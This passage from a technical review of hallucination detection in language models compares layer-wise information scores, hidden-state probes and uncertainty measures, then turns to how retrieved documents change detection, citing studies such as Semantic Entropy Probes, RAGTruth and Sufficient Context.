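| Name, no instruction | Yes | 1.2 | −6.8 |
| Excited, "Is this answerable?" | Yes | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Excited, answer or "don't know" | No | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Excited, no instruction | No | 0.2 | −7.7 |

LI scores the correct response higher in seven of the nine pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, for an AUROC of 0.78. The last layer also scores it higher in seven pairs and ties in the other two. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

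Six results from one story cannot settle which score is better, but they do not support the claim that the last layer is uninformative.

LI makes two errors here because its scores are strongly negative when there is no instruction. The model named the fish correctly without an instruction, but that response scored −6.8, far below the −0.7 and −1.4 of two wrong responses. Scores under different instructions are therefore not comparable, and a system using LI would need a separate threshold for each prompt.

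Kim and colleagues also point out that the two measures rank datasets differently. CoQA has the lowest last-layer value and the highest LI. They see this as a reason to distrust the last layer, but the disagreement alone does not show which measure is wrong. Determining that would require an independent measure of difficulty, such as the model's accuracy on each dataset.

Other research supports using layers before the last, though not necessarily adding up all the layers. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) measures how far a question's hidden state lies from the average for answerable mathematics questions. The gap between answerable and unanswerable questions peaked at about 0.98 to 1.09, at layer 2 in a Llama model, layer 4 in Mistral and layer 5 in Qwen. By the last layer it had fallen to between 0.44 and 0.48, because the answerable questions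 had moved towards the unanswerable ones. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, 2026) also finds stronger signs of hallucination in intermediate layers than in the last, but it selects a single layer and reports better detection than existing methods.

The path that a prediction takes through the layers seems less informative. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to find the layer at which a model settles on its prediction. Models tended to settle later when they were wrong, but the relationship was weak. Across datasets and models, including Llama-3-8B, 97% of the correlations were positive and 80% were below 0.3.

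### Answerability or shared wording?

LI may separate answerable from unanswerable questions because answerable questions have more in common with their passages. The question about the whaling treaty's name is unanswerable but shares "1937" and "treaty" with the passage. In another unanswerable question, "What did the 1952 treaty prohibit?", the passage doesn't help predict "1952".

A score that depends only on shared wording would flag the question about 1952 but not the one about the treaty's name. If most unanswerable questions in a dataset resemble the one about 1952, this score could have a high AUROC without measuring answerability.

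*Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that the association between a question and its context can change while answerability stays the same. It measured this association as pointwise mutual information, which gives LI's last-layer term when divided by the number of question tokens. Models received questions from Google searches along with 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which was marked as containing the answer, and the position of that document varied. The mutual information and the accuracy rose and fell together, and both were lowest when the key document was in the middle. The answer was available in every ordering, so the score tracked how well the model could use the documents.

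The effect on accuracy was modest and depended on the model. With 10 documents, Llama-3-8B answered 54.0% of questions correctly in the ordering with the highest mutual information and 49.3% in the one with the lowest. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 71.6% and 71.3%. With 30 documents, that version did slightly better in the ordering with the lowest mutual information, at 65.1% against 64.4%. The theoretical argument assumes that the context contains the answer, so it does not extend to unanswerable questions.

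These results make it plausible that a passage's effect on predicting a question is related to the quality of the answer. They also show that a score may be low because the passage lacks the answer or because the model has trouble using a passage that contains it.

The 74.78% accuracy on SQuAD is the best evidence that LI measures more than whether a question and passage share a topic, because crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions about the same passages as the answerable ones. LI could still be detecting finer differences in wording. If a writer makes a question unanswerable by changing a date or a name, LI might reflect the unfamiliar word rather than the missing answer.

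Matched pairs would be a stricter test. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) observes that common benchmarks construct unanswerable questions independently of any answerable counterpart. It instead pairs each solvable linguistic puzzle with an unsolvable version, made by deleting a single example from the context. LI could be tested the same way. Deleting only the words "right and gray whales" from the treaty passage would make the question about what the treaty prohibited unanswerable without changing the question or its overlap with the passage. If LI still fell reliably, shared wording could not explain the drop.

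CondaQA is already close to this design, since it pairs the same questions with several edited versions of a passage. Where an edit removes the answer, comparing LI before and after the edit would be more informative than an AUROC over the whole dataset, which mixes different passages and questions.

Other methods that look for irregularities inside a model have failed on matched prompts. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested 12 ways in which the parts of a model might disagree when a question is unanswerable, including signals based on how representations change across layers. None separated the matched prompts well enough to be useful. The paper's proposed explanation is that uncertainty spreads consistently through the model, so its parts don't disagree. A single direction in the hidden states did separate the prompts.

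The failure does not refute LI, which is not one of those 12 methods and adds the layers' readings together instead of looking for conflict between them. But Kim and colleagues attribute hallucination to information lost as it passes between layers. The negative results are a reason to test that explanation separately from LI's performance as a detector, since a score can work for reasons other than those its developers propose.

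### Later use of LI

No independent replication of the answerability or prompt experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest follow-up, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), adapts LI for conformal prediction. This technique returns a set of candidate answers and uses past examples to choose the set's size, so that it contains an acceptable answer with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the past ones.

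Their version of LI measures how much the question helps the model predict a sampled answer, so unlike the original, it can score a right and a wrong answer differently. They combine this score, with equal weight, with the share of samples that give the same answer. They then compare the combined score with SConU-Pro, an existing conformal method.

The hardest test calibrated the size of the answer sets on one academic subject and applied it to another. Averaged over five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of sets without an acceptable answer fell from 0.144 to 0.119, and the average set shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. On CoQA, the sets also shrank, but the share without an acceptable answer was slightly higher than with SConU-Pro for both models tested (0.226 versus 0.223, and 0.221 versus 0.220).

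These results suggest that an LI-like score can help rank answers, but they do not replicate the original findings. Half of the combined score is answer frequency, and the published comparisons do not isolate how much LI contributes to the improvement. Wang and colleagues also rescale LI separately for each question, so that the lowest-scoring sample gets 0 and the highest gets close to 1. This removes the differences in LI level between questions, which are needed to detect unanswerable ones.

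*When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) mentions LI among methods that combine information across layers but does not test it as one of its eight baselines. Its results also show that generalising from a few models is risky. On SQuAD, perplexity detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.762 for gemma-2-2b but only 0.549 to 0.562 for the other three models. The published LI experiments cover two model families, both from 2024.

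## What do other methods read from the hidden layers?

LI converts each layer's hidden states into token probabilities and needs no labelled examples. Most other white-box methods train a probe, a small classifier that uses numbers recorded inside the model to predict a property such as whether an answer is correct. These methods differ in what they record, which layers they use and what the probe learns to predict.

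### How a probe works

A developer builds a probe in four steps:

1. Record: run the model on several hundred or several thousand questions and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer.
2. Label: mark each case, for example as a right or wrong answer.
3. Train: find weights w and a constant b for which the formula below gives high values to wrong answers and low values to right ones.
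4. Use: save the hidden state for a new question at the same place and apply the formula.

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose a hidden state h has only two numbers, and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For h = (1.0, 0.5), the sum w·h + b is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the probe's estimated probability of an error is 0.73. In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a hidden state has about 4,000 numbers, so the probe has about as many weights and can easily fit chance patterns in its training examples. Developers limit this with regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

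A trained probe adds almost no computation, but training it requires labels. A probe's success shows only that the hidden state contains information about the property. The model may not use that information when it generates text.

### Answerability without abstention

In an early study, Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) found that Flan-T5, given a plain prompt, tried to answer nearly all of the unanswerable Google questions, for an F1 score of 5.7. A probe trained on the hidden state of the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, scored 86.1 with the same prompt. The hint that made the model abstain far more often barely changed the probe's score (86.2).

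Across three models and three datasets, the plain-prompt probes scored between 75.5 and 90.4. Probes on the input embeddings, where no layer has yet combined the question with the passage, scored at most 48.4. A probe trained on one dataset was somewhat less accurate on the others but stayed well above the input-embedding baseline.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether a model uses this information by altering the first token's hidden state so that no linear classifier could recover answerability from it. The F1 of Flan-UL2's own replies on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model uses the information. The change also reduced exact matches on answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%, so its effect was not limited to answerability.

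The probe may partly detect how well the question and passage match. For the Google questions, the unanswerable version paired each question with a similar but wrong paragraph from the same article. The same doubt applies to LI, since neither result separates a missing answer from a poorly matched passage.

### Semantic entropy from one answer

Probes trained on correctness need reference answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training a probe to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they save a hidden state from one answer, sample ten more answers and compute the semantic entropy of those ten. The probe learns to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy is high or low.

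The cut-off between high and low entropy is the value that makes each group as uniform as possible, measured by squared distance from the group's mean. With entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the cut-off falls between 0.2 and 1.4. After training, the probe needs no sampling. It can also estimate the entropy from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, with slightly lower accuracy.

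Across models and datasets, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95. Some of the highest figures came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which allow few distinct answers. A probe could therefore score well on this dataset just by recognising the question type.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the supporting passages for TriviaQA questions, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had been trained without any passages.

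Semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness were about equally good at detecting wrong answers on tasks seen in training. On tasks absent from training, the semantic entropy probes had AUROCs 2.2 to 10.5 points higher (on a scale of 100), but still below those of methods that sample ten answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from hidden states than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the outside world.

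The probe also inherits semantic entropy's blind spot for repeated errors, because training teaches it to treat them as safe.

Later tests cast some doubt on the advantage of semantic entropy probes on new tasks. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that moving to a new dataset lowered the probes' AUROC by 11.67% on average, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA, an older method that trains a small neural network to predict correctness.

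### Does a layer's update follow its attention?

Zhang and colleagues look at how hidden states change between layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's hidden state. Its attention part adds information gathered from other tokens, and its feed-forward part adds information drawn from the model's parameters, including stored facts. The running total is known as the residual stream:

x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

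Here a_ℓ is the attention output at layer ℓ and m_ℓ the feed-forward output. The ICR score estimates which of the two dominates an update:

1. Average the layer's attention scores to find how much the current token attends to each token in the text.
2. Measure how far the update, x_ℓ − x_(ℓ−1), points towards the hidden state of each of those tokens, and convert the results to proportions.
3. Compare the two sets of proportions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each set from their midpoint.

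Suppose a token gives 0.9 of its attention to "1937" and 0.1 to "treaty". If the update has the same proportions, the score is 0 and attention seems to be driving the change. If the update has the reverse proportions, the score is 0.53 bits, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a larger contribution from the feed-forward part.

The ICR Probe averages the scores over tokens to get one number per layer, then feeds these numbers to a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. It outperformed the five other methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. SAPLMA scored higher in the other two, both on TriviaQA.

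The comparison with attention, however, explains only part of this result. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Gemma-2's attention scores with equal values, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06. The remaining signal measured how concentrated each update was on particular tokens. The probe can therefore work fairly well without information about the balance between attention and stored knowledge.

### Letting the probe weigh the layers

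Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues use the hidden states themselves in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. Their method, CLAP, takes the state after every layer at the end of an answer and compresses each one to 128 numbers. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, then processes the compressed states in layer order, like words in a sentence. It can learn to give more weight to the layers that matter for a particular answer.

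CLAP did only slightly better than a simple probe on the last layer. Its AUROC, averaged over up to three datasets, was 0.1 to 2.5 points higher across five models when both methods trained on each model's most likely answers. A simpler classifier can also use several layers. For Llama-7B, a linear classifier on all the compressed states, concatenated, did slightly better than CLAP on familiar data. On one test with new data, both scored about 57, and on another, CLAP scored 55.8 and the linear classifier 54.4. These scores on new data are all close to the chance level of 50.

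Suresh and colleagues also label refusals as hallucinations, because they want to find responses that contain a correct fact. Their scores therefore measure something slightly different from how well a method detects false statements.

CLAP can help a system decide which answers to regenerate. When CLAP flagged an answer, the system replaced it using DoLa, a technique that favours tokens whose probability rises between an intermediate layer and the last. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, 42.1% of ordinary responses were free of hallucination, compared with 49.1% when DoLa was used for every response. Using DoLa only for flagged answers raised the share to 53.8%, because DoLa had made some correct answers wrong.

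### Three entropies at every layer

*TriLens*, by Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), is closer to LI because it also uses the logit lens. At each layer, it applies the lens separately to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, and computes the entropy of each resulting distribution. It then feeds these entropies, 84 for a model with 28 layers, to a small neural network.

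Yang and colleagues expect these entropies to fall steadily through the layers when an answer is correct, and to stay higher or fall unevenly when it is not. Entropy does not depend on which tokens are likely, so the attention and feed-forward readings can both have low entropy while favouring different tokens. Adding a measure of this disagreement improved the AUROC by only 0.001 on average.

The three readings contribute different information. A linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.814 using only the residual stream's entropies and 0.878 using all three readings. Repeating the residual entropies three times to match the number of inputs did not improve the probe's performance.

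With the neural network, TriLens had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94 on three models and four datasets. Yang and colleagues report that it beat the ICR Probe in all 12 combinations, by 12.1 points on average. That margin is doubtful because their four ICR figures for Gemma-2 match those in the original ICR paper to four decimal places, even though one study used SQuAD 2.0 and the other cites the original SQuAD. If they took the figures from the earlier paper, the two methods were not evaluated on the same test.

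TriLens also reads finished answers that the experimenters supply, and in HaluEval both the right and the wrong answers come with the dataset. So the scores may partly reflect how a model responds to errors it didn't make. When other researchers retrained the ICR Probe on prewritten answers, its average AUROC was only 0.578, so the source of the answers can matter a great deal.

| Method | What it reads at each layer | Numbers per layer | Reported AUROC |
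|---|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe | Match between update and attention | 1 | 0.73–0.84 |
| CLAP | Compressed hidden state | 128 | 0.68–0.89 |
| TriLens | Entropy of three logit-lens readings | 3 | 0.81–0.94 |

CLAP's range covers averages over datasets, while the other ranges cover single combinations of model and dataset. The models and labels also differ, so the table is not a ranking of the methods.

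### One good layer or all of them?

The researchers who retrained the ICR Probe were Lee, Seo and Lim (2026). In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, they argue that simple probes on one layer capture nearly everything the more elaborate designs do. They gave three models with about 7 billion parameters a set of right and wrong answers written in advance, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. For each layer, they computed the average state for right answers, μ₀, and for wrong ones, μ₁. The difference is the mean shift:

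δ = μ₁ − μ₀

If the averages are (1, 2) and (3, 2), then δ is (2, 0), and a detector can score a new answer by how far its hidden state lies along δ. This single direction had an average AUROC of 0.834. A regularised linear probe on the whole hidden state reached 0.952, and replacing the probe with a neural network changed the result by at most 0.002.

Lee and colleagues also found that removing δ reduced detection to chance (0.499), which they take as proof that the direction is essential. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a linear probe has nothing to learn from once both classes have the same average, however much other structure the hidden states contain. The small gain from the neural network is better evidence that the signal is simple.

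The best layer was usually layer 14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen. Averaging the predictions of probes on the five most promising layers beat the best single layer by only 0.0004 to 0.0086, depending on the model and dataset:

| Layers used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| Five best layers, averaged | 0.954 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |

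Averaging all the layers worked worse than using the best single layer. The main benefit of using five layers is that developers don't need to know in advance which one is best.

Wang's study of automatic layer selection also found that the best layer varied with both model and dataset. Its selection rule uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of hidden states varies. The estimate compares each hidden state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, but only about 7% farther in ten.

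Intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and again near the end, where the peak is often higher. The rule picks the first peak, on the hypothesis that it reflects meaning while the later one reflects word choice. It skips a peak if the dimension then climbs steadily to a higher value over the next seven layers.

The new rule selected good layers, but on questions it did only slightly better than training a probe on every layer and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. The rule's average AUROC was 0.7253 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.8531 for Mistral-7B, against 0.7250 and 0.8457 for the simpler method. Its advantage was larger on summaries, at 0.771 against 0.712 for Mistral.

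Detection also depends on which token a method reads. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama answered "No", then said that both were American and ended with "So the answer is yes". A probe at the last token reads the model's state after this reversal. Reading the end of the first sentence instead improved every detection method in the study on average, especially for Llama, which often kept writing after it had answered.

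Kim and colleagues report that LI gains 23 points of accuracy on SQuAD when they add up all the layers instead of using only the last one. This is consistent with the table above, where the last layer was also the weakest choice, because a sum over layers can be more accurate than the last layer and still less accurate than a well-chosen intermediate one.

The methods also differ in how much information they take from each layer. A probe on a full hidden state uses thousands of numbers, and because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, a second layer adds little. LI reduces each layer to one number, using an output layer that fits the lower layers poorly. Combining several of these rough readings can offset their errors. The ICR Probe also benefits from using several layers. Removing the early, middle or deep layers of Gemma-2 lowered its AUROC by 1 to 11.5 points.

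The tasks also differ, since LI's accuracy is measured on judging whether a passage answers a question, while Lee and colleagues classify finished answers as right or wrong. Showing that LI needs every layer would require comparing the sum over all layers with the best single layer and the best few, choosing those layers on separate data.

### Recall or truth?

A probe that separates right from wrong answers may be detecting something that usually accompanies correctness rather than correctness itself. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling information it learned, even if that information is false.

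They distinguish two kinds of error. If a model has no information about a person called Brenda Johnston and outputs "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland", the answer has little to do with her name. If it outputs "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", it draws on a strong association between Obama and that city, although he was born in Honolulu. The second error involves the same kind of recall as a correct answer.

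Cheang and colleagues sorted errors automatically. They gave 12,293 unfinished factual sentences to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, blocked attention to the subject's name, and measured how much the predictions changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change exceeded the average for correct answers. About 16% of Llama's errors were association-driven, and the share rose to 29% for the most popular subjects.

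The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers for Llama. The first three are trained probes.

| Detector reads | AUROC, no strong association | AUROC, association-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
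| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Training the model to refuse had the same limitation. After training on errors without a strong association, Llama refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but after training on association-driven errors, it refused only 33% of new cases of that kind.

The sorting method explains part of the difference, because it selects errors that depend on the subject's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, and add that disrupting the hidden states directly also affected association-driven errors and correct answers in similar ways. Their probe on the last token used only the last layer, which other studies found to be a poor choice, so a better layer might improve on 0.69. That score is already well above chance, so there seems to be some information beyond recall.

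Lee and colleagues offer evidence that hidden states reflect more than recall. Their probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. If hidden states reflected only recall, those for a familiar myth should look much like those for a fact. They also changed Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states as it answered multiple-choice questions. Strengthening the mean shift made the model less truthful, and removing it made the model more truthful. Answer length alone gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, too low to explain the detection results.

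But people wrote the TruthfulQA answers, and the right and wrong ones may differ in style. Lee and colleagues tested whether the probe also worked on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on the prewritten answers, but the mean-shift direction from those answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing. The mean-shift direction from the model's own answers was almost unrelated to the one from the prewritten answers (a cosine of −0.095, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Even the directions from the three prewritten datasets had little in common, with a cosine of about 0.12.

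This failure is evidence against a single direction for truth that a developer could find once and use everywhere. It does not rule out probes trained on the model's own answers, such as the ICR Probe and CLAP. The errors that Cheang and colleagues found hardest to detect resemble the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses, since the model gives both with confidence. Adding a probe to a sampling method may therefore help least with the errors that sampling misses.

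### Learning from correct examples alone

Probes trained on correctness learn from labelled errors. Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could work without them. They represent the truth as an unknown set of correct statements, called a language, from a known collection of possible languages. The detector sees correct statements one after another and can check what the model would output. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer about whether the model produces anything outside the set.

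Detecting hallucinations is provably as hard as identifying the language itself, which is impossible for most collections of possible languages when every example is correct. For example, suppose the correct statements are either all the whole numbers from 1 upwards or only those up to some limit, and the model outputs every whole number from 1 upwards. The model hallucinates only if there is a limit.

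After the detector is given 1 to 50, it might report that the model never errs. But the limit might be 50, in which case further examples would only repeat those numbers, so after enough repeats the detector must change its verdict. The list can then continue with 51, 52 and so on until the detector changes back, and then repeat earlier numbers again. If this continues, the list eventually includes every whole number, but the detector never settles on one verdict.

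Labelled errors solve the problem because the detector can assume that the model is right until it sees a statement that is marked wrong and that the model would output. If the limit is 50, the number 51 will eventually appear marked wrong. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is then possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be listed one by one. Suresh and colleagues cite this result to support training on labelled examples.

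The theorem shows that correct examples alone cannot provide a general guarantee for unsupervised scores such as perplexity, semantic entropy and LI. A low score doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct without a further assumption, for instance that models are usually uncertain when they are wrong. That assumption fails for repeated errors.

The theorem does not show that unsupervised scores work badly in practice. It requires a detector to succeed for every language in the collection and every order of examples, and it gives no error rate for ordinary questions. Its detector is also given only the statements the model can produce, whereas real scores use probabilities or hidden states. Those probabilities and hidden states may reflect labelled errors, because post-training often includes feedback on wrong answers.

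The positive result also does not guarantee that a probe trained on a few thousand labelled answers will be reliable, because it assumes that every possible error eventually appears with a label and sets no limit on how long that takes. The mean-shift detector had labelled errors and still failed when the answers came from a different source.

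## How does detection change when the model answers from retrieved documents?

When a model answers from retrieved documents, a detector can compare the answer with those documents. Retrieval also creates new ways for an answer to go wrong, and it changes the probabilities and hidden states that most uncertainty scores and probes rely on.

### Where an answer can go wrong

Suppose a user asks, "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?" The correct answer is Old Trafford. A retrieval-augmented system can fail in several ways:

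- Nothing relevant: the search returns a page about the club's transfers. The model should say that the information is missing, but it may answer from memory.
- Partial document: the page mentions that the club moved to its present stadium in 1910 but omits the name, and the model fills the gap with a guess.
- False document: the page names Wembley, and the model repeats the error.
- Conflict with training: the page names Old Trafford, but the model has learned a strong association between the club and Wembley and gives that instead.
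- Right document ignored: the model has no strong belief of its own, but it misses the name in a long page or picks another stadium mentioned there.

Comparing the answer with the retrieved documents misses an error that the model repeats from a false document. It also flags a correct answer, such as "Old Trafford", that the model gives from memory after a failed search.

### Do models abstain when the documents fall short?

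Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separate failures of the search from failures of the model. They call a context sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. The label depends only on the question and the documents, so a page that wrongly names Wembley is still sufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a page that places him in Paris is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The page becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

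The researchers labelled 115 difficult cases by hand. The insufficient documents often still mentioned a name from the question. Given instructions and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels. Checking only whether the documents contained the reference answer matched 81%.

The table shows how five models from 2024 responded to these questions, as percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

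| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context, but they answered 15% to 40% of them incorrectly. This group has only 52 questions, so GPT-4o's 15.4% corresponds to eight errors.

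Adding documents also made models abstain less often. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. Some of that fall is desirable, because most FreshQA questions came with documents that contained enough information to answer them.

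A system that refuses to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. On larger datasets, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing. In other cases the model could answer without the documents, or the documents supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest.

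Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence in a small classifier, used to determine when the model should abstain. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma still answered, the largest gains in the share of correct answers ranged from 2% to 10%. For Gemma on multi-step questions, adding the label brought no improvement over confidence alone.

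### RAGTruth and its shortcuts

Most detectors of hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents have been tested on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, each responded to the same 2,965 inputs, producing 17,790 responses. The tasks are answering everyday questions from three passages, describing a business from structured data and reviews, and summarising news.

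Annotators marked the exact words that were wrong and gave each error one of four labels. The examples below assume a document stating that the club has played at Old Trafford since 1910 and that bombing damaged the stadium in 1941.

| Label | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Evident conflict | "The club plays at Wembley." |
| Subtle conflict | "Bombing destroyed the stadium in 1941." |
| Evident baseless information | "The stadium has 40 restaurants." |
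| Subtle baseless information | "Fans love its atmosphere." |

A true detail that the documents omit also counts as a hallucination, though an extra tag lets users exclude such cases. Two annotators labelled every response and agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of the marked passages.

Across RAGTruth, 43.1% of responses contained an error, and baseless information was much more common than information that contradicted the source. The first detectors did poorly. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to look for errors, found 97.9% of the responses that had them, but more than half of the responses it flagged had none. A Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth had an F1 score of 78.7, compared with 63.4 for GPT-4-turbo.

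Error rates differ so much between tasks that a detector can score well without checking any response. Llama-2-13B made errors in 95% of its business descriptions, 40% of its answers and 31% of its summaries. Based on the counts of Niu and colleagues, a detector that scored each response by the error rate of its task would have an AUROC of 0.79 on this model's responses. It would have an AUROC of 0.69 on those of Llama-2-7B, whose error rates vary less.

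The shortcut is even stronger when responses from all six models are mixed, because GPT-4 made errors in 14% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 66%. A score based only on the task and which model wrote the response would have an AUROC of 0.84. These figures cover the whole corpus, and error rates differ somewhat in the official test portion, so they can be compared only roughly with published results.

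### How should uncertainty respond to a document?

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) compares a model's uncertainty about the same question with and without a document. It proposes five constraints that a good uncertainty score should satisfy. In the first four rows, the document correctly names Old Trafford.

| Answer without document | Answer with document | Document | Uncertainty should |
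|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Supports the answer | Fall |
| Wembley | Wembley | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | Supports the new answer | Fall |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | Contradicts the new answer | Rise |
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Unrelated | Stay about the same |

The two constraints for changed answers follow from the premise that a wrong answer should have higher uncertainty than a right one. The other three are based on intuition. All five assume that the document is true and does not contradict itself.

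Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and EigV (the fractional count of meanings), on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. The scores consistently met only the two constraints for correct answers that the document supports. Both constraints require uncertainty to fall, so a score that fell after every document would also meet them.

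On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, uncertainty scores for Mistral and Llama 2 fell when the models were given a document, even an irrelevant one. Mistral's average EigV fell from 4.18 without a document to 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant one. Llama 2's semantic entropy fell from 4.86 to 4.37 with an irrelevant document and to 3.19 with a relevant one.

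A likely reason is that every sample can copy from the same document. If the model picks out "Wembley" from a page about a cup final, it may do so in all ten samples. An irrelevant page could also lead the model to reply each time that the page does not contain the answer.

Irrelevant documents lowered Llama 2's uncertainty on average, but most scores rose slightly when the model kept the same answer. The average fall must therefore come from questions on which its answer changed.

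Uncertainty also fell when the answer was wrong. When Llama 2 gave the same wrong answer with and without documents from a standard search tool, its average semantic entropy on PopQA dropped from 4.10 to 3.38. This test assumes that the document contradicts every wrong answer, although the search may have returned nothing useful. With hand-picked relevant documents, the drop was smaller (4.39 to 4.11) and not statistically significant. But in a second version of the test, which used an entailment model to find real contradictions, the scores also failed both constraints that require uncertainty to rise.

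A score that breaks these constraints can still be useful. With documents from the same search tool, semantic entropy averaged 3.0 to 3.2 for right answers and about 3.4 for wrong ones, so it still tended to rank errors higher. The main danger is in comparing scores between answers given with and without documents, because a threshold chosen for answers from memory would let through too many errors once the system starts retrieving.

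The proposed correction multiplies the uncertainty U by a factor that depends on how well the document supports the answer:

corrected U = U × (1.20 − 0.05 E − 0.05 R₁ − 0.90 R₂)

E measures whether the answers with and without the document agree. R₁ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and R₂ measures how well it supports the answer given with it. All three range from 0 to 1. If the model switches from Wembley to Old Trafford and the document names Old Trafford, the factor is 1.20 − 0.90, or 0.30. If the model still answers Wembley, the factor is 1.20 − 0.05, or 1.15.

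With MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, measuring support, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. It helped less with the constraint on repeated wrong answers, because the share of cases meeting that constraint rose from 36% to 50% on TriviaQA but stayed at about a third on the other two datasets. The factor of 1.15 is too small to undo the usual fall, since it would raise the average of 3.38 only to 3.89, below the original 4.10.

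Most of the correction comes from R₂, which is itself a hallucination detector. The main results do not include MiniCheck alone, so they do not show how much the uncertainty score adds to it. The correction also assumes that the document is true, so if the page names Wembley, the correction makes that wrong answer look more certain.

### Checking the answer against the documents

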